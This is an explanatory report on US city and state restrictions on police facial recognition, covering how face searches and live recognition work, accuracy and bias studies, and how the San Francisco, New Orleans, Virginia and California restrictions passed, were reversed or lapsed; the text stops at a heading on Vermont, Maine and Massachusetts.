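# What city bans on facial recognition reveal about a future backlash against AI

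## How do police use facial recognition, and how can a government restrict it?

Facial recognition software measures how similar two pictures of faces are. Police use it mostly to identify unknown people, such as a shoplifter filmed by a security camera. Between 2019 and 2021, about twenty US cities and a few states banned or limited police use of it, starting with San Francisco in May 2019. Some of those governments changed their minds within two years, while others have kept their restrictions.

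The city bans on facial recognition came from an early backlash against a form of artificial intelligence, if backlash means organised public opposition strong enough to change law, purchasing or investment. Judging these laws requires knowing how police use the software, because "facial recognition" covers several different activities, and a law can ban one and still allow another.

### How a face search works

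A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person (the probe image) with a database of known faces and produces a list of possible matches. The probe image may come from a security camera, a social media account or a victim's phone. Police databases usually hold mugshots, driving-licence photographs or both.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk from NIST, the US standards agency that tests these programs, describes the steps in between. The program finds and aligns the face in the probe image, and a neural network converts it to a string of numbers called a template. The program then compares this template with that of every face in the database and gives each comparison a similarity score. Each company uses its own scale, and the scores are not percentages or probabilities. Two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart score 6,803.72 with one company's algorithm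 and 0.4118 with another's, and both scores indicate a strong match.

The owner of the system therefore chooses a threshold, the score a face must exceed for the program to return it. Sometimes no face scores high enough, and the program returns nothing. If no threshold is set, the program lists the highest-scoring faces in order, however low their scores, and a person judges whether any of them match. Grother calls this "investigation", as opposed to "lights out" identification, in which the system's answer is accepted without human review. An unfiltered search always returns a top candidate, even when the culprit is not in the database.

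The software returns a list of possible matches, called the candidate list. More than one officer typically reviews it, according to the UK National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which assumed lists of up to 200 faces. The software supplies leads and a person makes the identification, but in the known US wrongful arrests, officers treated leads as stronger evidence than they were.

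The same evaluation shows how accurate the software has become and how much its results depend on the threshold. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose picture was among roughly 180,000 in the database, and the right picture came first every time. It also searched for people who were not in the database. At any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981, the algorithm found everyone who was in the database and returned no false matches for those who were not. At a lower threshold of 2,010, one search in twenty for an absent person returned a false match, and at 1,860 one in ten did. When the threshold was raised to 8,640, the system missed a tenth of the people who were in the database.

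These were good photographs, however, with the whole face visible and in focus. Grother says that a face search will succeed every time, but only if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is decent. Footage from a camera above a shop door may well not be clear enough. Poor pictures can cause false matches as well as misses, because very low resolution or a head turned away from the camera can raise the scores of strangers.

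### Phones, street cameras and handheld searches

Unlocking a phone with one's face uses the same comparison for a much easier task. The phone checks whether one face matches one stored template, its owner's. Engineers call this one-to-one verification. The owner cooperates, holds the camera at a convenient distance, and types a passcode if the match fails. In 2020, Madison, Wisconsin, banned its city departments from using facial recognition, but it still lets them use it to identify the user of a device.

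Live facial recognition scans passers-by in real time and compares their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. When a face scores above the threshold, the system alerts officers nearby, who decide whether to stop the person. A live camera checks everybody who walks past, whereas a face search begins with one person whom the police already have a reason to look for. Tracol (2025) notes in *The use of facial recognition technologies by law enforcement authorities* that live systems have drawn most of the criticism because they amount to a constant identity check on the general public. But police can run a face search on old footage, which they cannot do with live recognition, and so find out years later who attended a protest.

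In a use between these two, an officer photographs someone in the street and immediately searches for matches, usually getting a handful of candidates. In November 2026 Big Brother Watch (2026), a British civil liberties group, objected to a trial in which 100 London officers carry handheld devices for this purpose. Because the person is present, the officer can retake a bad picture, but can also act on a false match immediately.

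### Why a low error rate still yields false matches

The usual measure of a face-matching program's accuracy is its false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the program wrongly scores as a match. Apple claims a rate of about one in a million for the feature that unlocks its phones. A rate that low is little cause for worry on a phone, because the phone makes one comparison at a time.

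Take an illustrative police search of 10 million faces at the same rate. The expected number of false matches is the number of comparisons multiplied by the rate:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

So the search returns about ten wrong candidates. It probably also returns the culprit if he is in the database, but if he isn't, everyone it returns is innocent. The chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the false match rate and N is the number of faces in the database. Here that chance is more than 99.99%.

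The operator can raise the threshold as the database grows and accept more misses. Grother also points out that some algorithms do not follow the formula and keep their rate of false alarms roughly constant at any database size. The false match rate also varies with sex, age and origin, which became a main argument for the bans.

Another problem with live scanning is that few of the people scanned are wanted. In a second illustrative case, 50,000 people pass a camera that gives one false alert for every 10,000 faces. Two of those people are on the watchlist, and the system has a 90% chance of spotting each.

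| | Calculation | Expected alerts |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts | 50,000 × 1/10,000 | about 5 |
| True alerts | 2 × 0.9 | 1.8 |

The system wrongly flags one innocent face in 10,000, but only about a quarter of its alerts are right. In arguments about live facial recognition, one person often quotes the first figure and the other quotes the second.

Real deployments can be much more accurate than this example. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in London over a year, or about one in 300,000, and 962 arrests. Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. Eight of the ten were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*, though the force called the sample very small.

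Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) includes a day close in size to the illustrative case. On 12 December 2025, the system scanned 40,766 faces and compared them with a watchlist of 9,233 people. It produced 15 alerts, none of which the force recorded as false, and police made one arrest. At a phone's false-match rate of one in a million, that many comparisons should have produced about 375 false alerts, so the system must have been running at a far stricter setting than a phone does.

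Strict settings do not solve the rarity problem. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported that British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at busy London stations and got one false alert and no correct ones. The error rate per face was about the same as the Metropolitan Police's, but the error rate per alert was 100%. We can't tell from these figures whether hardly anyone on the watchlist passed the cameras or the cameras missed them.

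### The legal instruments, from strictest to loosest

A government can restrict police use of facial recognition in several ways. These differ in what they forbid and in who must act for the restriction to end. The second difference may matter more to whether a law survives. The US examples below come from Tracol.

| Instrument | Example | Who must act to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | San Francisco; Oakland | The council, by repealing it, or a higher government, by overriding it |
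| Moratorium | California; Vermont | Nobody, if it ends on a date; the legislature, if it ends only on approval |
| Council approval | Pittsburgh | The council, by approving a police request |
| Limits on crimes or evidence | New Orleans; Alabama | The council or legislature, by amending the rule |
| Liability to lawsuits | Portland, Maine; King County, Washington | The body that created the right to sue, by removing it |

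A ban is a law that forbids a use with no end date, even if it contains large exceptions. Boston, for example, lets its police use a match that another agency produced, provided that nobody in Boston asked for it. Oakland forbids its departments from acquiring, retaining, requesting or accessing the software. Without the word "requesting", officers could ask a neighbouring force to run the search. Bans have no special legal protection, and Tracol observes that lawmakers can undo them. A city's ban is also open to preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or forbids the laws of a lower one.

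A moratorium forbids or suspends a use until a set date or until a condition is met. The difference matters because a moratorium with an end date lapses unless lawmakers extend it. California's three-year moratorium on facial recognition in officers' body-worn and handheld cameras expired on 1 January 2023 because its supporters had not won a vote to extend it. Vermont instead forbade police use in 2020 until the legislature approves it, and later added an exception for investigations of child sexual exploitation. In effect, this is hardly weaker than a ban, because a legislature can repeal a ban too. Companies can also declare moratoriums, and can start or end them without lawmakers' consent. In June 2020, Amazon suspended police use of its face-matching software for a year.

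Some cities require council approval for facial recognition instead of banning it outright. When such a law covers surveillance technology in general, it is called a surveillance oversight ordinance, and city departments must get the elected council's approval before they buy or use the technology. Pittsburgh's law, from September 2020, covers facial recognition and predictive policing software. Use is prohibited until the council approves it, so the police must persuade the council to allow it. But a council majority that favours the technology can approve it without repealing the law, and in an emergency the city's public safety director can authorise temporary use for up to 90 days without a vote.

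Some governments let police use facial recognition but limit which crimes they can use it for or how they can use a match as evidence. New Orleans lists 39 crimes for which officers may request a search, from murder and rape to simple robbery and stalking. Officers must first exhaust other ways of identifying the person, then satisfy a supervisor, though not a judge, that they have reasonable suspicion. Alabama bars police from making an arrest on a match alone. Colorado requires a warrant for tracking people or identifying them in real time, and Rutgers' *Slowing Down Artificial Intelligence in Policing* (2026) lists it and Washington among the states that also require testing and reporting. Britain is also regulating the technology rather than banning it. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog.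 Rules like these are easy to loosen gradually, because adding one crime to a list is a much smaller political step than repealing a ban.

Liability to lawsuits comes last because, on its own, it stops nothing in advance and only gives people a claim afterward. Portland, Maine, entitles a person whom the police scan in breach of its ordinance to at least $1,000 per violation, and King County, which includes Seattle, also lets people sue. The weakness is that people may never learn that their face turned up in a search. But both places combine the right to sue with a ban, so people outside the government can enforce it.

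The ranking is rough, because Maine's state law may well constrain a detective more than a city ban with a generous exception and nobody checking compliance. Maine forbids local police departments to own the software, allows searches through other agencies only for serious crimes and a few other cases, such as missing people, and keeps unlawfully obtained results out of court.

### When a restriction counts as durable

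A restriction is durable if it still limits the technology in practice ten years after lawmakers passed it or, for a younger law, if it has survived a serious attempt to repeal it. A law that the police work around does not count, even if it remains on the books. California's moratorium does not qualify, however this definition is read. San Francisco's ban, the oldest, will not be ten years old until May 2029, so for now a city ban can qualify only by surviving a serious repeal attempt, and one that nobody has tried to repeal is untested.

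Genetically modified (GM) crops and nuclear power are useful comparisons because organised opposition changed the law on both decades ago, long enough to apply the ten-year test. GM crops are plants whose genes scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually by inserting genes from another organism. For both technologies, some restrictions lasted and governments dropped others, so we can look for what the lasting ones had in common.

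## Why did San Francisco and other cities ban police facial recognition?

On 14 May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's elected council, voted 8–1, with two members absent, to stop city departments from using facial recognition. The board then amended the text and passed it 10–1 on 21 May and again on 4 June, and it became law without Mayor London Breed's signature. Catherine Stefani cast the only vote against it each time. She said the amendments had not settled her questions about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019).

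### A short ban inside a long law

The ban is one subsection of a 22-page law, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019). City departments may not "obtain, retain, access, or use" face recognition technology, or any information that comes from it. The definition covers any automated or semi-automated process that helps identify or verify a person by their face, including face searches and live recognition. A department that receives a match by accident does not violate the law if it did not ask for the match and records it in an annual report.

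San Francisco's ban does not cover federally regulated parts of the airport and port, and it does not restrict companies or residents. The District Attorney and the Sheriff can exempt their investigations by certifying in writing that they need a particular technology. Anyone could sue the city to stop a violation, but not for damages, after giving it 30 days to fix the violation.

The rest of the ordinance sets oversight rules for other surveillance tools, including licence-plate readers, security cameras, gunshot detectors and software that monitors social media. A department that wants such a tool must publish a report on the tool's likely effects and get the board to approve a written policy, and the city's Controller audits the results every year. In an emergency, departments can skip these steps for up to seven days. The facial recognition ban applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the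 chapter, so it appears to have no emergency exception.

Facial recognition was the only technology the board banned outright, but it doesn't seem to have taken up much of the debate. sf.citi's *Surveillance Legislation* (2019), a memo from a technology-industry group to its members, summarises the discussion on 14 May. Supervisors asked about the number of staff the police would need for the paperwork (two to four, the police said), about any risk to bus passengers if the board rejected the transport agency's policy, and about drones at fires. None of the questions in the memo is about facial recognition. Aaron Peskin, the law's sponsor, told his colleagues that the law was meant only to make sure the public was comfortable with surveillance, not to limit it.

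San Francisco's law grew out of an incident in which a licence-plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. MIT Technology Review reported that the city paid her $495,000. The Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the city's rethinking of surveillance to her case. It also names Matt Cagle, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), among those who helped draft the law.

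### What the police gave up

The San Francisco police gave up very little when the city banned their use of facial recognition. They had run a trial of the technology from 2013 to 2017, according to TechRadar's *San Francisco has banned police from using facial recognition*, and said they had not tested it since.

The police may have been closer to using the software than that suggests. In a September 2019 letter, published in MuckRock's *SFPD DataWorks Plus* (2019), they disclosed that DataWorks Plus had added a face recognition module to the mugshot database it supplied them. They also listed emails from January and March 2019, shortly before the vote, with price quotes attached, but withheld the quotes, so we can't tell what DataWorks Plus was offering. The department said it used no facial recognition and was complying with the ban.

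The first practical problem was that the ban, read literally, made it illegal for a city department to own a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. In December 2019 the supervisors fixed this by 11 votes to none, with Stefani in favour. The amendment, *Acquisition, Retention, and Use of Surveillance Technology* (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, 2019), lets a department keep such a device if the feature came with it, cannot be deleted and stays unused. It also limits lawsuits to people affected by a violation, and to violations that the city has failed to correct.

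### What the bias studies measured

Campaigners argued that the software made more mistakes with Black people and women, and most of the numbers in the debate concerned this bias. They also argued that even flawless software would be dangerous. According to CFJC Today's *Public safety, civil rights groups battle over face ID tech* (2019), Cagle said that it would threaten people's ability to join a protest or sit in a park without the city tracking them. Better software strengthens this objection to tracking, even as it weakens the argument about bias.

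The best-known numbers came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested whether commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men's faces from women's. The test used official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. A dermatologist classified each person's skin tone on a six-point scale. The table gives the share of faces that each program got wrong.

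| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Tossing a coin would give an error rate of 50%, so 34.7% is very poor, especially on posed portraits. The European pictures tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analyzed the South African parliament's photographs separately, because they were consistent and showed a wide range of skin tones. The programs still did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates between 23.8% and 36%.

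But none of these programs identified people. A gender classifier sorts one photograph into one of two categories, whereas a face search compares the templates of two photographs. Buolamwini and Gebru left identification to future work. Their results were a good reason to suspect that face searches had similar gaps in accuracy, but did not show that police software would return the wrong woman a third of the time.

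The ACLU tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software, by searching 25,000 public arrest photographs for every sitting member of Congress. The test cost $12.33, and the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested (Snow, 2018, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*).

Congress has 535 voting members, so the test involved about 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 misidentified members matched a single mugshot, the false match rate was roughly one in 480,000 comparisons. The software still misidentified about one member in nineteen.

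People of colour made up about 20% of Congress but 11 of the 28 false matches, or nearly 40%. Those are small numbers, but if every member had faced the same risk of a false match, a split at least that lopsided would happen by chance less than once in fifty tests.

Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the tool wrongly, according to Inverse's *Amazon Responds to ACLU's Highly Critical Report of Its Rekognition Software*. The ACLU had kept the default similarity setting of 80%, and Amazon said it advised police to use at least 95%. A stricter setting would have reduced the false matches, but a busy police department may well keep the default. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it set no threshold. The test was also limited because no officer reviewed the matches and the ACLU did not measure how often Rekognition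 found people who were in the database.

The largest study, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million mugshots, visa and immigration photographs, and border-crossing images of 8.49 million people. Most systems apply the same threshold for similarity scores to everybody. If an algorithm tends to give pairs of strangers in one group higher scores, more of those pairs exceed the threshold, and the group gets more false matches.

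They found that false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. In the immigration photographs, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several Chinese algorithms did well on East Asian faces. In the US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false matches than men in all the data. Misses varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

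The factor of 100 comes from one-to-one comparisons, such as those made by a phone or passport gate. Searches of a whole database usually had similar gaps. NIST ran the algorithms on 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found more false matches for African American women, according to Price's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). But some of the most accurate algorithms had no detectable gap, so the size of the problem depended on which product a police force bought. Amazon did not take part, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, so the study could not settle Amazon's argument with the ACLU.

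These results are also hard to apply to detectives. Grother and colleagues point out that when police search without a threshold, differences in the algorithm's false match rate do not matter, and the outcome depends on the person who reviews the candidate list. They did not test reviewers. They also complained that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition.

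Both sides cited the NIST results to support their positions. EPIC, which campaigns for privacy, led with the factor of 100 in *NIST Study Finds Extensive Bias in Face Surveillance Technology* (2019) and repeated its call for a worldwide moratorium. The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents manufacturers, emphasised that the software worked far better across racial groups than people had been told. Neither interpretation could have influenced San Francisco's vote, because NIST published the study seven months later, in December 2019.

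### From San Francisco to Minneapolis

Somerville, Massachusetts, voted unanimously for a ban in June 2019, within weeks of San Francisco. Oakland's council voted for its ban in July and Berkeley's in October. By early 2020, Brookline, Northampton and Cambridge, all in Massachusetts, had also passed bans. Nearly all the early bans came from the San Francisco Bay Area and Massachusetts, and the local ACLU was campaigning for them in both places.

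On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests against police violence spread across the country. The protests made both of the campaigners' arguments more pressing, because large crowds were marching against the police in front of cameras. Boston's police commissioner, William Gross, told the city council that he did not want the technology while it was unreliable, and on 24 June the council voted 13–0 for a ban. The same day, the New York Times reported that Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false match.

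In September 2020 Portland, Oregon, went further than any city before it. One ordinance banned city departments from using facial recognition, and another banned private businesses from using it in places open to the public, such as shops, restaurants and hotels, from January 2021. The second ban meant that Jacksons, a chain of convenience stores, could no longer use the software to decide whom to let in.

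Minneapolis banned police use in February 2021, also by a unanimous vote. Jackson, Mississippi, and Madison, Wisconsin, had already passed bans, and New Orleans had passed restrictions, so the movement had spread well beyond the two regions where it began.

### The companies stop selling

Three large technology companies announced limits on facial recognition within four days in June 2020. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of its software. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to US police until a national law governed it.

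These announcements affected news coverage more than police work. Microsoft said it was not selling to US police departments anyway, and IBM was not a major supplier. Specialist companies that did sell to the police, such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI, made no such promise. The pauses probably mattered more as a signal to city councils, since even manufacturers seemed to agree that the police should wait.

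Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. Microsoft had said its pause would last until there was a federal law governing the technology, but Congress passed none in the next five years. In 2024 Microsoft also barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM's withdrawal was narrower than it sounded. In 2023 the company won a British government contract worth £54.7 million for a biometrics system that includes face matching for police and immigration officers.

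### The case against a ban

The San Francisco police department did not campaign against the ordinance. Its spokesman said the department looked forward to legislation that balanced privacy with public safety. Tony Montoya, the president of the officers' union, defended the technology more directly, conceding that it was still imperfect but saying that it gave investigators leads. That is a reasonable defence of face search, as long as officers treat a match only as a lead.

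Stop Crime SF, a residents' group, wanted a moratorium instead of a ban. Its vice-president, Joel Engardio, told the Associated Press that the city should avoid "problematic technology" for now but be able to reconsider it when it improved. This is a good answer to the argument about bias, and the NIST study later supported it by finding some algorithms with no measurable gap between demographic groups. But it doesn't address the concern of Cagle, who feared what the city could do with software that worked. Other local critics were worried about San Francisco's many car break-ins and wanted police to go on collecting video from shops and residents without extra paperwork.

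Daniel Castro, of the industry-backed Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued for safeguards instead of a ban. He told the Associated Press that he would be surprised if San Francisco's ban succeeded in many other cities. About twenty other cities had followed with bans or other limits by the end of 2021.

### Why the bans passed

One explanation is that councils copied a ready-made text. The ACLU of Northern California's *Surveillance Toolkit* contains a model ban with blanks for the name of the city, and much of its wording is San Francisco's. The model mentions San Francisco's ban, so it must have been written later. But San Francisco had added its ban to a kind of oversight law that was already standard in the Bay Area. Golden Gate Xpress reported that Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, had helped draft similar ordinances in Santa Clara, Davis, Berkeley,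 Oakland and Palo Alto. A ready-made text explains why the bans came so quickly and look so alike, but it doesn't explain why councils wanted to pass them.

Local politics made San Francisco willing to ban police facial recognition. In November 2018, nearly 60% of its voters approved stronger data privacy guidelines. The city prides itself on protecting immigrants, and campaigners warned that facial recognition would help federal agents find them. The coalition behind the ordinance was also unusually broad. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists members including the local Democratic Socialists and the Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns to limit federal power. The Los Angeles Times found hardly any local opposition.

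The bans were also easy to approve because the police had little to lose. San Diego's police were among the first big users of facial recognition, but when California's moratorium forced them to shut down their system in January 2020, a police spokesperson said the shutdown was unlikely to have much of an impact, according to Business Insider.

Bans were less successful where someone had a stake in the technology. In Washington State, home of Amazon and Microsoft, legislators gutted a proposed moratorium in 2019 after companies and police objected. The Massachusetts legislature voted for strict statewide limits in 2020, but Governor Charlie Baker refused to sign them and got a weaker law. Detroit's police regularly used face searches, and the city council renewed the contract in September 2020, three months after Williams's arrest there became national news.

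Minneapolis is an exception to this pattern. Its council banned the technology even though its police had used Clearview AI's software and face searches run by the county sheriff. Floyd's death is the obvious reason, and it also helps explain why bans reached cities far from the Bay Area and Massachusetts. It cannot explain the 2019 bans, which passed a year before it.

Public opinion explains much less about why cities passed the bans. In a Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 American adults in November 2021, 46% said widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea for society, 27% said it would be a bad idea and 27% were unsure. Pew's 2019 survey, taken soon after San Francisco's vote, found that 56% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. People in San Francisco or Boston may have thought differently from the rest of the country, and many of those who approved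 still had worries. About two-thirds of the 2021 sample expected police to use the software to watch Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods more than others.

Still, these figures are weak evidence of a national demand for bans. A well-organised minority persuaded sympathetic councils to ban a technology that most of their police forces barely used, and few influential people objected. Those conditions helped the bans pass, but did not show what would happen once crime rose and the police objected, as they soon did in New Orleans.

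## Which bans were reversed, and which lasted?

New Orleans banned police facial recognition in December 2020 and allowed it again nineteen months later. Virginia replaced its ban with rules after a year, and California let its moratorium run out. Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont kept their restrictions, but all three let police use the technology in some cases.

### How New Orleans gave up its ban

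For years the New Orleans police denied using facial recognition. In November 2020, The Lens, a local news site, reported that detectives had been getting face searches from the FBI and the Louisiana State Police. Superintendent Shaun Ferguson told the city council he hadn't known that his department had access to them. The council voted 6–1 the next month to ban the technology, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing* (2020).

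The law also banned software that predicts crimes, software that follows people through video footage by features such as their clothing, and devices that imitate phone masts to intercept calls. City officials could still use a face match if nobody in the city had requested or known about it.

Councilman Jason Williams had drafted a much broader law with Eye on Surveillance, a local campaign group, but the council removed most of its oversight rules. The ban's supporters also disagreed about what would justify lifting it. Williams and Councilwoman Helena Moreno wanted it in place at least until the city had a thorough policy or the software became more reliable. Marvin Arnold of Eye on Surveillance didn't think better software would be a good reason to lift it. The police wrote a policy in 2022, which removed one of the arguments for the ban.

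Political support for the ban had also weakened by then. Murders in New Orleans had fallen to their lowest level in decades before the ban, but the city had 145 in the first half of 2022, more per head than any other US city, as Myers reported in *New Orleans reinstates police use of facial recognition, reversing earlier ban*. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, the police and the NOLA Coalition, a group of more than a hundred businesses and local organisations, pressed the council to lift the ban. Williams, who had helped to ban the technology and had since become district attorney, told the council it "could be an amazing tool", according to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023).

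In February 2022 Councilman Eugene Green proposed legalising all four tools. He later replaced that proposal with a narrower one, which the council passed 4–2 on 21 July. It let detectives request a face search for 39 listed crimes and let police use the imitation phone masts. Insurance Journal reported that the bans on crime prediction and on tracking people by their features stayed in place.

The police still could not run searches themselves. A detective had to send the picture to the Louisiana State Analytical and Fusion Exchange, an office where police agencies pool information. Its staff compared the picture with mugshots and other photographs, and sent back a match only if several of them had independently agreed on it.

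At the July meeting, Councilwoman Lesli Harris asked Sergeant David Barnes how often the police had used facial recognition before the ban and what the results were. He had no figures. "You have no data, sitting here today," Harris told him, and she voted no. Nobody seems to have kept count, so the lack of figures didn't prove that face searches were useless. But four council members approved the technology even though the police had campaigned for months without naming a crime it had solved.

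Two weeks later the council voted 6–0 to add some safeguards. Police had to report every quarter on their requests and any arrests, and could not use face searches to investigate abortions or consensual sex between adults. The sponsors had also wanted a judge to approve each request, but dropped this after the criminal court's judges objected that nobody had explained the technology to them, according to The Lens' *Council passes 'guardrails' ordinance on police use of facial recognition* (2022). Jenny Fischman, a member of the public, asked why the council had legalised something the judges didn't understand.

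### Thirteen searches and no arrests

The first results came a year after the repeal. Between 1 October 2022 and 1 July 2023, officers made 15 requests. They cancelled one because they had already identified the suspect, and the department's policy ruled out another, which concerned identity fraud.

| Outcome of the 13 searches | Number |
|---|---|
| No match | 8 |
| Match that police judged to be bad | 2 |
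| Match to one man, but police arrested another | 1 |
| Match in a case still open | 2 |
| Arrest of the person matched | 0 |

The thirteen searches work out to about one every three weeks, in a city that had been averaging 24 murders a month when the council voted. Detectives hardly used the software, which the mayor had called "a tremendous stride towards greater public safety". The rules reserved it for cases in which everything else had failed, and thirteen searches are too few to measure how well it works.

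All 15 requests concerned Black people. The searches had not led to any false arrests, according to NCJA's summary of a Politico analysis covering the period up to August 2023. Councilman JP Morrell, who had voted against the repeal, called the police's use of the system "wholly ineffective and pretty obviously racist". Testing the charge of racism would require knowing the race of the suspects in all the crimes for which police had usable pictures. A federal audit later counted 19 requests in 2023, one of which produced a helpful match, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*.

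### Project NOLA's live alerts

Those figures covered only official channels. Officers were also getting live alerts from Project NOLA, a nonprofit that runs a private camera network from the University of New Orleans campus. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed in May 2025 that officers had been receiving these alerts for two years. The newspaper knew of no earlier case in a major American city. The Marshall Project (2025) reported that police had used the alerts in dozens of arrests.

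Project NOLA has about 5,000 cameras on homes, businesses and churches, and about 200 of them can match faces, its founder, Bryan Lagarde, told Axios (*New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*). Most of those 200 are in and around the French Quarter. When the authorities announce that they want someone for a felony, Lagarde or another supervisor adds that person to the watchlist. If a camera finds a likely match, the system sends the match and its location to officers' phones. Project NOLA has no formal agreement with the city. Lagarde says the cameras' hosts provide the oversight, because they can switch the cameras off.

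The 2022 law allowed a face search only as a last resort, after a crime, and through the state's fusion centre. Live alerts met none of these conditions. This is an example of displacement, in which a restricted activity moves to another agency, company, place or technology that the restriction does not cover. It is disputed whether the law covered the alerts, and Anne Kirkpatrick, by then the police superintendent, wasn't sure. She told NPR that she had paused the alerts in April 2025, before the story came out, because they might break the city's rules (Michigan Public, 2025).

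Williams defended the arrangement, telling the Washington Post that a tip from Lagarde was no different from one from a neighbour looking out of her window. The comparison is weak because the system checks every passer-by against a list of wanted people, which no neighbour could do. It would fit an ordinary camera whose owner happened to see a crime.

Kirkpatrick's pause applied only to her own officers. Lagarde said the state police and federal agencies, including the US Marshals and the Drug Enforcement Administration, still received automatic alerts (French 2025, *New Orleans May Hand Its Police Live Facial Recognition Tech*). A city council has no authority over these agencies, even when they use cameras on its streets.

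### The ordinance that failed

Green and Councilman Oliver Thomas then proposed making live facial recognition legal. Their ordinance would have allowed its use to search for missing people and to investigate 49 actual or attempted crimes, from murder to purse snatching. The city could have hired Project NOLA or built its own system, the option Kirkpatrick preferred.

Recent events seemed to favour them. On New Year's Day 2025 an attacker drove a truck into the crowd on Bourbon Street, and in May ten inmates escaped from the city's jail. Kirkpatrick said facial recognition had helped to identify one of them on the day of the escape. Green pointed to two other suspects whom Project NOLA's cameras had found, and asked critics to name a case of abuse. The privacy group EPIC answered in *Project Dystopia* that the police had already sidestepped modest limits, and it wanted the council to restore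 the 2020 ban instead.

Immigration enforcement became the main obstacle. The ordinance forbade using its data to enforce immigration law, but a new state law, Act 399, made it a crime for local officials to refuse requests for cooperation from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports immigrants. Morrell said he would vote no because an officer who obeyed the ordinance could go to jail under the state law. A 2012 agreement with the federal government still kept New Orleans police out of most immigration work, but the city was asking a court to end it.

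Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the ordinance in August 2025. His campaign told Axios that the ordinance needed more study, including of the new state law. Fear of crime had led New Orleans to lift its ban, but the city declined to go further, partly because of concern about the federal government.

Moreno, who had opposed the 2022 repeal, has since become mayor. On 31 August 2026 the city announced that, despite being short of cash, it would not apply to the Model Cities Initiative, a $300 million federal programme that pays for high-tech policing if local officials help with deportations (Ludwig, 2026, *Trump Wants "Model Cities" With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said "No"*). This decision did not restore the ban. Project NOLA's cameras were still watching the French Quarter that summer, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You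 Know*.

### Virginia and California

Virginia's ban also followed the discovery that police were already using the technology. In 2020 the Virginian-Pilot reported that detectives in Norfolk had used Clearview AI, which searches billions of photographs copied from the internet. The legislature then banned local police from buying or using facial recognition from July 2021 unless a later law authorised it. The ban did not apply to the state police, but it led police departments around Washington, DC, to shut down a face-search system they had shared.

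Virginia eased its ban within a year. Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* linked the retreat there and elsewhere to rising crime and more lobbying by the technology's developers. From July 2022, Virginia's local police could use face searches for specified purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a victim or a body. They could not use the technology to track people in public in real time or cite a match in a warrant application, but a defendant could use a match as evidence of innocence.

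Virginia also required the software to find the right person at least 98% of the time in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This requirement directly addresses the argument about bias but does little about poor-quality pictures.

California's moratorium ended without a repeal. Phil Ting, a member of the State Assembly, first proposed a law without an end date, but the version that passed in 2019 lasted only three years. Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, had already decided not to put face matching in them, so most departments gave up little under the moratorium. In 2022 State Senator Steven Bradford tried to make it permanent, but his bill failed in the Senate. Because the law would expire on its own, police groups only needed to block his bill and didn't have to win a majority for facial recognition.

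### Vermont, Maine and Massachusetts

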